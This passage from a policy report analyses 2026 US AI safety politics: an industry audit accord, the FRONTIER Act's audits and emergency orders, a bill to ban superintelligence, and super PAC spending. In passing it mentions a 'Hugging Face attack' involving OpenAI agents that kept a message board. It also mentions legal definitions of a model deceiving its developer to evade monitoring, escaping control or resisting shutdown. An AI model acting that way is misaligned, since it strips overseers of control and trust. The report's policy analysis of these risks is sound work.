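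The accord made it easier to oppose a law. A Republican worried about the Hugging Face attack could now tell voters that the president had acted and the companies had agreed to be audited. The accord also matched what Johnson had asked for two weeks earlier. Members could endorse it to support Trump and still appear to take AI seriously.

The accord did less to address the arguments for a law. No court can enforce it, so a company that finds the audits too expensive can stop them. External auditors might have caught the message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, but only if the company gave the auditors access to internal tests and acted on what they found. After the November controversy over the ties between Huang, one of the signers, and a suspected Chinese agent, Senator Elizabeth Warren used him as her example of a chief executive who couldn't be trusted to police himself.

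Having signed, the companies also can no longer easily claim that outside audits are impractical, and several bills before Congress would make audits compulsory. Tillis had already suggested turning industry rules into law. If developers miss the December deadline, supporters of regulation will have a simple example of why voluntary rules aren't enough.

Little evidence suggests that the accord reduced interest in legislation among members who already wanted it. By 4 December there were three bills, including the FRONTIER Act, that would have let the government block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues considered two of them the strongest so far. But Democrats had won both chambers in the meantime, so those bills don't show how the accord would have affected a Republican Congress. The accord probably had the greatest effect on Republicans who had not yet taken a position, and they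 are the hardest group to observe.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched a House caucus on AI safety with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the AI Kill Switch Act. They named 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposed regulation. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus had 29 members, eight of them Republicans.

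Only one of those eight House Republicans, Obernolte, had signed the September letter. The other seven were now willing to join a group with "AI safety" in its name. The letter's other two Republican signers, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, were not among the founders. Three of the eight represent Utah, where Republican state legislators such as Doug Fiefia have defended state AI laws. Republicans had just lost both chambers in an election in which many voters cared about AI, which probably made it easier for them to disagree with the White House.

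The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and write new ones, keep offices informed, and speak publicly about AI safety. After a serious incident, it would bring developers, outside experts and officials together to brief members (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026)). These briefings may be its most useful work, because after the July attack Congress depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on three researchers the company had let in. A caucus cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor, but it gives members who don't sit on a relevant committee a way to take part.

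The caucus's members disagree about what the guardrails should be. Casar and Yassamin Ansari want to ban superintelligence, while Whitesides says the choice between doing nothing and "banning AI altogether" is a false one. Lori Trahan and Obernolte co-wrote a bill that would have overridden many state rules on AI developers. Trahan has since rewritten it to preserve stricter state laws, and Obernolte has not endorsed the new version. The caucus can probably agree on incident reporting and perhaps on audits, but with both Casar and Obernolte as members, it is unlikely to endorse anything close to a ban.

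Members of Congress also disagree about who among them should handle AI. As of October, Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A long argument over jurisdiction would benefit AI companies, but the committee leaders have their own reasons to start one.

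### The theory of focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political situation favours action. He called the short period when all three conditions hold a policy window. A crisis can help open one by drawing attention to the problem. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough, so advocates need to have their proposals ready beforehand.

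Thomas Birkland examined these crises more closely in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as something sudden and fairly rare that causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. A standard example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill legislation for years without passing it, but the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill.

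The Hugging Face attack fits this definition only partly. It was sudden, and it suggested that something worse could happen. But it harmed few people outside the affected companies, and there was nothing to film. The information also came out slowly, first in OpenAI's disclosure in July and then in the METR assessment five weeks later. An AI company can control when the public learns of an incident like this more easily than an oil company can after a spill reaches a beach.

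Members of Congress had proposals ready when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Lieu had already drafted his kill switch bill, and Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page draft on AI on 4 June. But a bill written before a crisis may not fit it. Lieu's bill benefited most from the attack, yet it might not have applied to it. The bill covers systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

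By 4 December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Eleven bills from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even that progress is weak evidence for the theory, because the draft came out before the attack and the safety provisions had gone to a different committee, which had not yet held a hearing on them.

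Kingdon's theory can explain the delay, since Johnson and Trump opposed new rules and the third condition was missing. But it can explain almost any failure afterwards, because at least one condition usually looks weak once a bill has died. The theory is easier to test with a prediction made in advance. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, supporters have bills ready, and 64 percent of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. If Congress still passes nothing in 2027, the president's veto would be one explanation, but it would be harder to argue that the attack opened much of a policy window.

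About a month after Huang's November scandal broke, congressional leaders had agreed to put chip limits in the defense bill. By then the limits had committee approval and fitted Trump's stated policy on China, while frontier safety rules had neither advantage in September. A visible failure probably does much more to speed up a measure already close to passing than to rescue one the Speaker and president oppose.

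Without the July attack, Hawley would have had nothing to investigate, and the ten House members' letter would have been much weaker. The investigation and the letter are public positions and demands for information, which advocates had struggled to obtain in hundreds of meetings. Neither required a member to vote for a binding rule.

### Company insiders as witnesses

Members of Congress have good reasons to listen to company insiders. Someone who has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI may know about internal tests and ignored warnings that no outside expert could have seen. Insiders also don't seem hostile to the industry. In *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Kapko (2026) reported that Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. However, his six-page letter was dated one day after Coxon's announcement, so work on it was probably well under way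 before Coxon said anything.

An employee who resigns to give a warning usually loses money or career prospects, which makes the warning more credible than one from an executive whose company might gain from regulation. Trump's question about why industry leaders would ask for rules gives some reason to doubt Amodei, but very little reason to doubt Coxon, who had left. Critics have charged since 2023 that industry leaders make such requests to keep out competitors.

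Still, a sincere insider can be wrong. People who are already worried about AI may be more likely to take jobs at a company such as Anthropic, and those who resign in public are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay. Coxon's claim about extinction within a decade was also a forecast. His years at two companies made him a good witness on whether they rushed safety work, but helped him much less in predicting what AI will do in the 2030s. Amodei, who has better access to Anthropic's models than almost anyone, in 2025 put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that outcome is broader than extinction.

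Advocates would do better to ask insiders for facts than for probabilities, which a member of Congress can do little to check. If an employee says that managers saw the agents' message board in May and left it running, for example, Hawley can ask OpenAI for the records. In April 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a package that includes support for AI whistleblowers. Protecting them would help Congress get this kind of evidence from employees who want to keep their jobs, not only from those who have decided to leave.

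## The FRONTIER Act and the bill to ban superintelligence

In 2026, advocates could ask members of Congress to support a moderate bill or a more far-reaching one. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, would require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and obey emergency orders about dangerous models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September, would ban building superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules. Neither was law by early December, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

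### Three versions of one bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft also covered cybersecurity, research funding and job statistics, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported. Obernolte and Trahan split it up and put the rules on catastrophic risk in a separate bill.

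LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors. Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin are Republicans, and Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam are Democrats. All six had backed the June draft, so the bill neither gained nor lost a sponsor from the July changes.

The table compares the versions. A dash means that nobody has reported a change.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
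|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed auditor to judge its safety measures | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | – |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Broader reporting |
| Federal power to stop a model | None listed | Emergency orders | – |
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at the development of AI models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Only those weaker than the federal law |
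| Expiry of the override | After three years | None | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | – |

The June column is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the November column is based on Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This is called recursive self-improvement, and researchers think it is one of the main ways AI could escape human control. The July bill has no specific rule about it.

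The bill as introduced in July would take fewer powers from the states than the draft, but it has no time limit. Saxena's article, written in September, still described a three-year override.

### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives companies more duties as they get bigger. The lightest duties apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a report with each new model, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), loss of control of a model, and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving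 its developer to get around monitoring.

A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company is following the plan.

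That audit would check only whether a company keeps its promises, so the very largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their measures are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. They would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and recommend corrections. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about them, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether that plan is adequate.

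It is less clear whether the company has to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* pointed out in June that the draft couldn't force a company to do so. A Trahan aide replied that the introduced bill would require companies to do exactly what the auditor considered necessary. The July text only partly does this. No clause directly orders a company to make the corrections, but the Under Secretary must write rules about circumstances "mandating corrective action". Those rules could create a duty to make the corrections, or define it so narrowly that it hardly ever applies.

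The companies would also choose their own auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient with a large client. The bill tries to offset this by requiring auditors to show that they are independent of the industry, and by letting the government revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor approved turn out to be unsafe. But it also protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

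Two gaps matter more for extinction risk. First, a laboratory with $20 billion from investors but no product to sell would have no revenue, so it would not need a safety plan or either kind of audit. Second, the Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If they could one day train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

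### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and is based on a preliminary judgment. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can issue this order without warning the company. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as the facts support a new finding.

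Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

In return, companies would benefit because the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably stop officials from using an export rule instead, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. The bill would also give developers written reasons, deadlines and a court to appeal to.

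The power covers training and internal use, so the government could act before the public saw a model, which matters a great deal for extinction risk. But the danger has to be "present or impending". People who fear superintelligence mostly worry that the last safe moment to stop comes early, when a system still looks manageable and nobody can prove that harm is close. The Commerce Secretary might act too late by waiting for proof, or lose in court by acting without it. The Secretary is also a political appointee, and might never use the power under President Trump, who has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover.

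### Catastrophe as a legal test

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

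Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) found nearly the same test in the June draft. The reference to evading control covers loss of control, which the 2024 Romney framework left out.

The low threshold lets regulators act without first agreeing that AI could kill everyone. The bill also gives them information about smaller failures that might come first. The Hugging Face attack did far less than $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours as a loss of control.

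The bill has no separate category for extinction, however, so a model that might injure 51 people and a model that might kill eight billion trigger the same duties. Any difference in treatment has to come from the bill's standard for acceptable safety, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

To illustrate how this might work, suppose a developer expects a model to save a million lives by speeding up medical research. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 820,000, so it passes. At 1 in 1,000, expected deaths rise to 8.2 million, and it fails. A licensed auditor would therefore have to estimate the probability of extinction, which is what experts disagree about most. Andrew Ng's hypothetical estimate for the Senate was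 below 1 in 10 million. At that level, there would be fewer than 820 expected deaths, and almost any useful model would pass.

The bill also doesn't settle whether the loss of all future generations counts towards the size of a catastrophe. Many people who work on extinction risk think those generations are most of what would be lost. Some of them would reject the comparison altogether, because they don't think a company should be allowed to take even a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone in exchange for better medicine.

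Two other phrases narrow the test. Requiring a "foreseeable and material" risk excludes dangers that a company can plausibly call speculative. The phrase "single incident" fits an engineered pandemic well, but it poorly describes a slow loss of control in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems over years and find that they can't take them back. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include much military use.

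### Supporters and opponents

The clearest support from companies came through trade associations. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council as supporters of the June draft. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from groups that represent the industry.

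OpenAI published a blueprint in the same week as the draft. According to Transformer, it proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, run mandatory tests of the most capable models, but without the power to "approve or block deployments". The July bill requires no approval before release, but an emergency order would block a deployment. In the same week as the draft, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, which is closer to what the emergency power allows. Both statements came before the FRONTIER Act, so they are only a guide to what the companies think of it.

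Audits may be less contentious. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party auditing. If so, companies are most likely to resist emergency orders and any duty to obey the auditors.

Unions and many advocacy groups opposed the draft because it would preempt some state laws. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said that any attempt to restrict states was "not acceptable" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft a potential "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it, and a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan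 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Other people who care about AI safety thought the trade was worth making. Anton Leicht, a policy writer quoted by Transformer, argued that the bill would start building the expertise the federal government needs to oversee AI, and that waiting for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would lose valuable time. Transformer called the draft the best AI safety bill yet. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, later called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

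State officials had defeated two attempts to bar them from regulating AI. The July bill would block less state regulation and give states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could receive the incident and audit reports and sue a developer for up to $1 million a day. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as those the bill would override. Those states would give up laws they can strengthen at any time for a federal law they can only help enforce. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children.

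Some of the July changes answered the critics. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Peters crediting researchers, experts and advocates with improving the bill. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before the bill's introduction, but the emergency orders take up about 16 pages, so the sponsors had probably drafted them before the disclosure.

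Party leaders had reasons to stall the bill that were unrelated to company money. According to Transformer, House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the November elections, and House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The White House disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Public opinion was not an obstacle. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

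In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package combining the bills. Then Democrats won the elections, and Trahan no longer needed a Republican-run committee to act first. Her revision gives unions and state officials most of what they asked for, but she may have to advance it without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and, if everyone voted, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

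### The ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

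The second definition comes much closer to extinction risk than anything in the FRONTIER Act, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, so regulators would have to judge from smaller experiments. The first definition is easier to test but may cover too much. It only requires a system to match people, while most definitions of superintelligence require it to surpass them, and a court might decide that some models already on sale match people across a broad enough range of tasks.

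The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

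Much depends on which models count as "advanced", and the summary gives no threshold of computing power. A threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, would be a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and would affect many more developers, including some that do not claim to be at the frontier.

The length of the pause is just as uncertain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after President Obama signed the law that created it, and writing its major rules took longer. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by appointing an agency head who approved weak rules. Developers could then resume work, with official approval for their models from the agency that supporters had wanted.

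MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming" that day. It later became S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar and Yassamin Ansari, an early House sponsor, are both Democrats. The bill therefore started with no Republicans among its leaders, while half the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were Republicans.

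### A request between the two

In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill that fell between these two. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. As introduced, the bill would require developers to give the government detailed information about how they built and trained their systems. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's obligations for developers, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

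This demands more than the FRONTIER Act ordinarily does, because the government itself evaluates models and a company that refuses to cooperate can't release its model. It is much weaker than a ban, because a developer that cooperates can keep building. Members who doubt that AI could cause extinction also have a reason to vote for the bill, since an evaluation might prove them right. Testing each new model is not enough for advocates who think a superintelligent system would be uncontrollable no matter who tested it.

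Smaller bills from 2026 include the kill switch proposals from Lieu and from Senator John Kennedy, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

### Whether slowing down helps China

Opponents of almost any AI safety law argue that it will help China. They say that American companies lead, and that a law that slows them will let Chinese developers catch up and gain a military and economic advantage. They also argue that the law would not make anyone safer, because Chinese developers would still build the dangerous system. This last claim is the most important for extinction risk. Someone who is very worried about AI could accept it and oppose a pause, if they trusted American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones.

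The argument about competition with China is weak against the FRONTIER Act. Audits and reports take staff time, but training can continue meanwhile, and only an emergency order would stop a model. Houchin used China as a reason to support the June draft, saying that the country should not regulate itself into "falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. The argument is much stronger against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because the pause would bind American developers immediately, while an agreement with China would still be only a goal.

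Supporters of a pause reply that winning the race is worthless if nobody can control the resulting system. The strength of this argument depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose extinction is 10 percent likely if an American developer builds superintelligence first and 20 percent likely if a Chinese developer does. An American pause that lets China win would then double the risk. But if the pause has a better than even chance of leading to an agreement under which nobody builds the system, it lowers the overall risk. If the two developers are equally likely to lose control, a pause with any chance of producing an agreement lowers the risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much safer American developers are and whether China would agree to stop.

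Some company leaders say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition. These promises require nothing of the companies until somebody else acts, and Sanders's office chose the quotations to support its own bill. Still, they undercut the claim that a pause is unthinkable for the industry.

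The ban bill's pause ends when an American agency has its rules in place, whatever China does. A bill that authorised a pause but started it only when China accepted the same limits would answer the objection better and give American negotiators something to offer. But the pause wouldn't start if the talks failed, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years think there isn't time for this approach.

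Any agreement would need a way to catch cheating. A large training project would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. But tracking chips doesn't show what they are computing, so each country would also have to let the other monitor work inside its data centres, without giving away commercial or military secrets. Verification would get harder as developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips.

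Export controls don't need China's consent, so they are the easiest reply to offer a sceptical member of Congress. If they keep Chinese developers further behind, American companies can slow down without losing the lead. They may make Chinese leaders less willing to negotiate, but the United States could offer to relax them as part of a deal. Sanders's data centre bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would block exports of advanced chips to countries that have no laws protecting people from AI. China could then get chips by regulating its own developers. Enforcement would be difficult, because officials would have to judge whether a country's laws genuinely protected people and stop smuggling.

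### Asking for a lot or a little

Supporters of the ban bill sometimes argue that it improves the chances of more moderate bills even if it never passes. A Republican who would never vote for a pause might find audits reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The opposing theory is that a bill led by Sanders and Casar makes AI safety look like a left-wing cause, so Republicans who might have supported audits come to see them as the first step towards a ban.

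Research on social movements gives the first theory some support. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) found that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as radical ones became more prominent. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on animal rights and climate activism, in which people supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than radical demands. A ban bill is a radical demand pursued by ordinary means, so these experiments give little reason to expect the effect from it. The participants were also members of the public, who don't face the pressure from party leaders and primary voters that members of Congress do.

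The FRONTIER Act had its three Republican sponsors six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence, so the ban can't have attracted them. After the announcement, George Whitesides contrasted his bipartisan AI safety caucus with a ban to make his more moderate request look sensible, as the first theory predicts. Some Republicans joined the caucus, but their party had just lost an election, which may explain their joining better than the contrast with a ban does.

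Opponents can use the same contrast. In mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a ban, although the ten House members who wrote to him that week had asked for much milder rules. Still, Johnson had preferred light regulation for months and could have made the same argument even if Sanders had never announced a bill.

Obernolte may have stopped supporting the bill because Trahan's revision weakened the override of state laws that he had helped write, so the loss of his support also doesn't show that the ban bill drove Republicans away. Better evidence would be private statements from Republicans who had been considering the FRONTIER Act that the ban bill had put them off, or an experiment that showed the ban to only some congressional staffers and then asked all of them about audits.

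The parties may also divide less neatly than the second theory assumes. Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggested that their alliance could be part of a wider political realignment. A Republican lead sponsor would do more than softer wording to keep a ban from becoming a partisan cause. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal shows that a Republican can sponsor something considerably stricter than voluntary audits.

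An advocate's choice between the bills also depends on what each would do if it passed. The FRONTIER Act is much more likely than the ban to get 60 votes in the Senate, and its incident reports and emergency orders could matter in a real loss of control. But it would let a company build superintelligence if the expected benefits looked large enough. An advocate who thinks nobody should build it can support the bill as a first step, but should tell the member's office that the aim is a ban, because a member who learns this later may feel misled.

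## Super PACs for and against AI regulation in the 2026 elections

Rival networks of super PACs were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional races in 2026 while members of Congress sponsored bills on frontier AI. One side wanted light federal rules that would replace state laws, and the other wanted stricter oversight. People who work in AI or invest in it funded much of the spending on both sides.

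### The Fairshake model

The campaign for lighter AI rules copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake's main donors are the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of an online tracker of political money. It funds one committee that backs Republicans and another that backs Democrats. The committees' ads usually don't mention cryptocurrency.

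In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat and a critic of the crypto industry, and he lost. Ohio had become strongly Republican, so he might have lost anyway. But if other members of Congress even suspected that the money had beaten him, the spending on this one race could make hundreds of politicians wary of criticising crypto. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, with the votes of 18 Democratic senators, though some of them probably favoured it already.

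A super PAC's threat works best when a member of Congress loses nothing by keeping quiet. Few voters own cryptocurrency, so hardly anyone would punish a senator for dropping the subject. Weigel (2025) argued in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that AI was different because public anger at the industry was growing faster than many people in both parties had expected. A member who went quiet on AI to please a super PAC might therefore annoy voters.

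### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the AI industry's version of the crypto network Fairshake, started in August 2025. The two share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to help candidates who favour data centres. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that would override state laws.

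Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and a bipartisan super PAC also called Public First. Guardrails Alliance is smaller and more hostile to the industry. Two Democratic operatives launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers and unions, according to *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026).

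Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project. By 22 June, the committees had spent only about $1.9 million, according to the unofficial tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

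| Group | Largest known donors | Money announced | Reported spending for or against federal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | $140 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | More than $80 million | $26.4 million |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million | None (state races) |
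| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and unions | $5 million, with a goal of $15 million | At least $1 million |

The spending figures for the two big networks are sums of the totals their super PACs reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Those totals are for early December and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its pages on the separate committees, *Think Big* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). American Mission's $16.3 million comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

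### Announced money and reported money

Leading the Future announced far more money than its super PACs reported. In January 2026, it said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site. The lead committee's report, published by the FEC (2026), shows $50.3 million for that period. Some of the difference could be money for the nonprofit, and some was probably pledges, because Andreessen and Horowitz did not give half of their $50 million until February 2026.

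The network's super PACs have probably raised about $76 million, little more than half of the $140 million announced. Transformer reported that the lead committee had received $75.5 million by the end of March. Citation Needed gives a later total of $80.8 million for the whole network, but this appears to count one transfer twice. It credits Think Big with raising $5.5 million, but only $500,000 of Think Big's money came from outside the network, according to Transformer.

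Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, NDTV Profit reported, but its three super PACs disclosed only $26.4 million of spending on federal candidates. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for the House. The rest may have paid for ads about AI policy that didn't ask anyone to vote for a candidate, or for staff and other expenses.

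Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million later. Anthropic says that neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election, though many people assumed that the first would pay for election ads. Even so, the gifts can cover the nonprofit's other costs, which leaves more of its unrestricted money for elections. Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million under their own names, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

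Scripps News reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, but that share may be too high. When the group announced the $80 million on 30 June, a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If Anthropic's second gift was in addition to the $80 million, its share was closer to 40 percent.

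Both networks hide where some of their money comes from or goes. Transformer pointed out in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly named donor, but that its gift couldn't be the source of the money the nonprofit passed to super PACs. Someone else must have given at least $5.5 million by then. On the other side, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, which concealed who ultimately received it (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

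### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores is the only candidate that Leading the Future has spent money to defeat. As a New York assemblyman, he was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. He then ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the winner. His platform included independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch, which put his views closer to those of AI safety advocates than almost any other candidate's.

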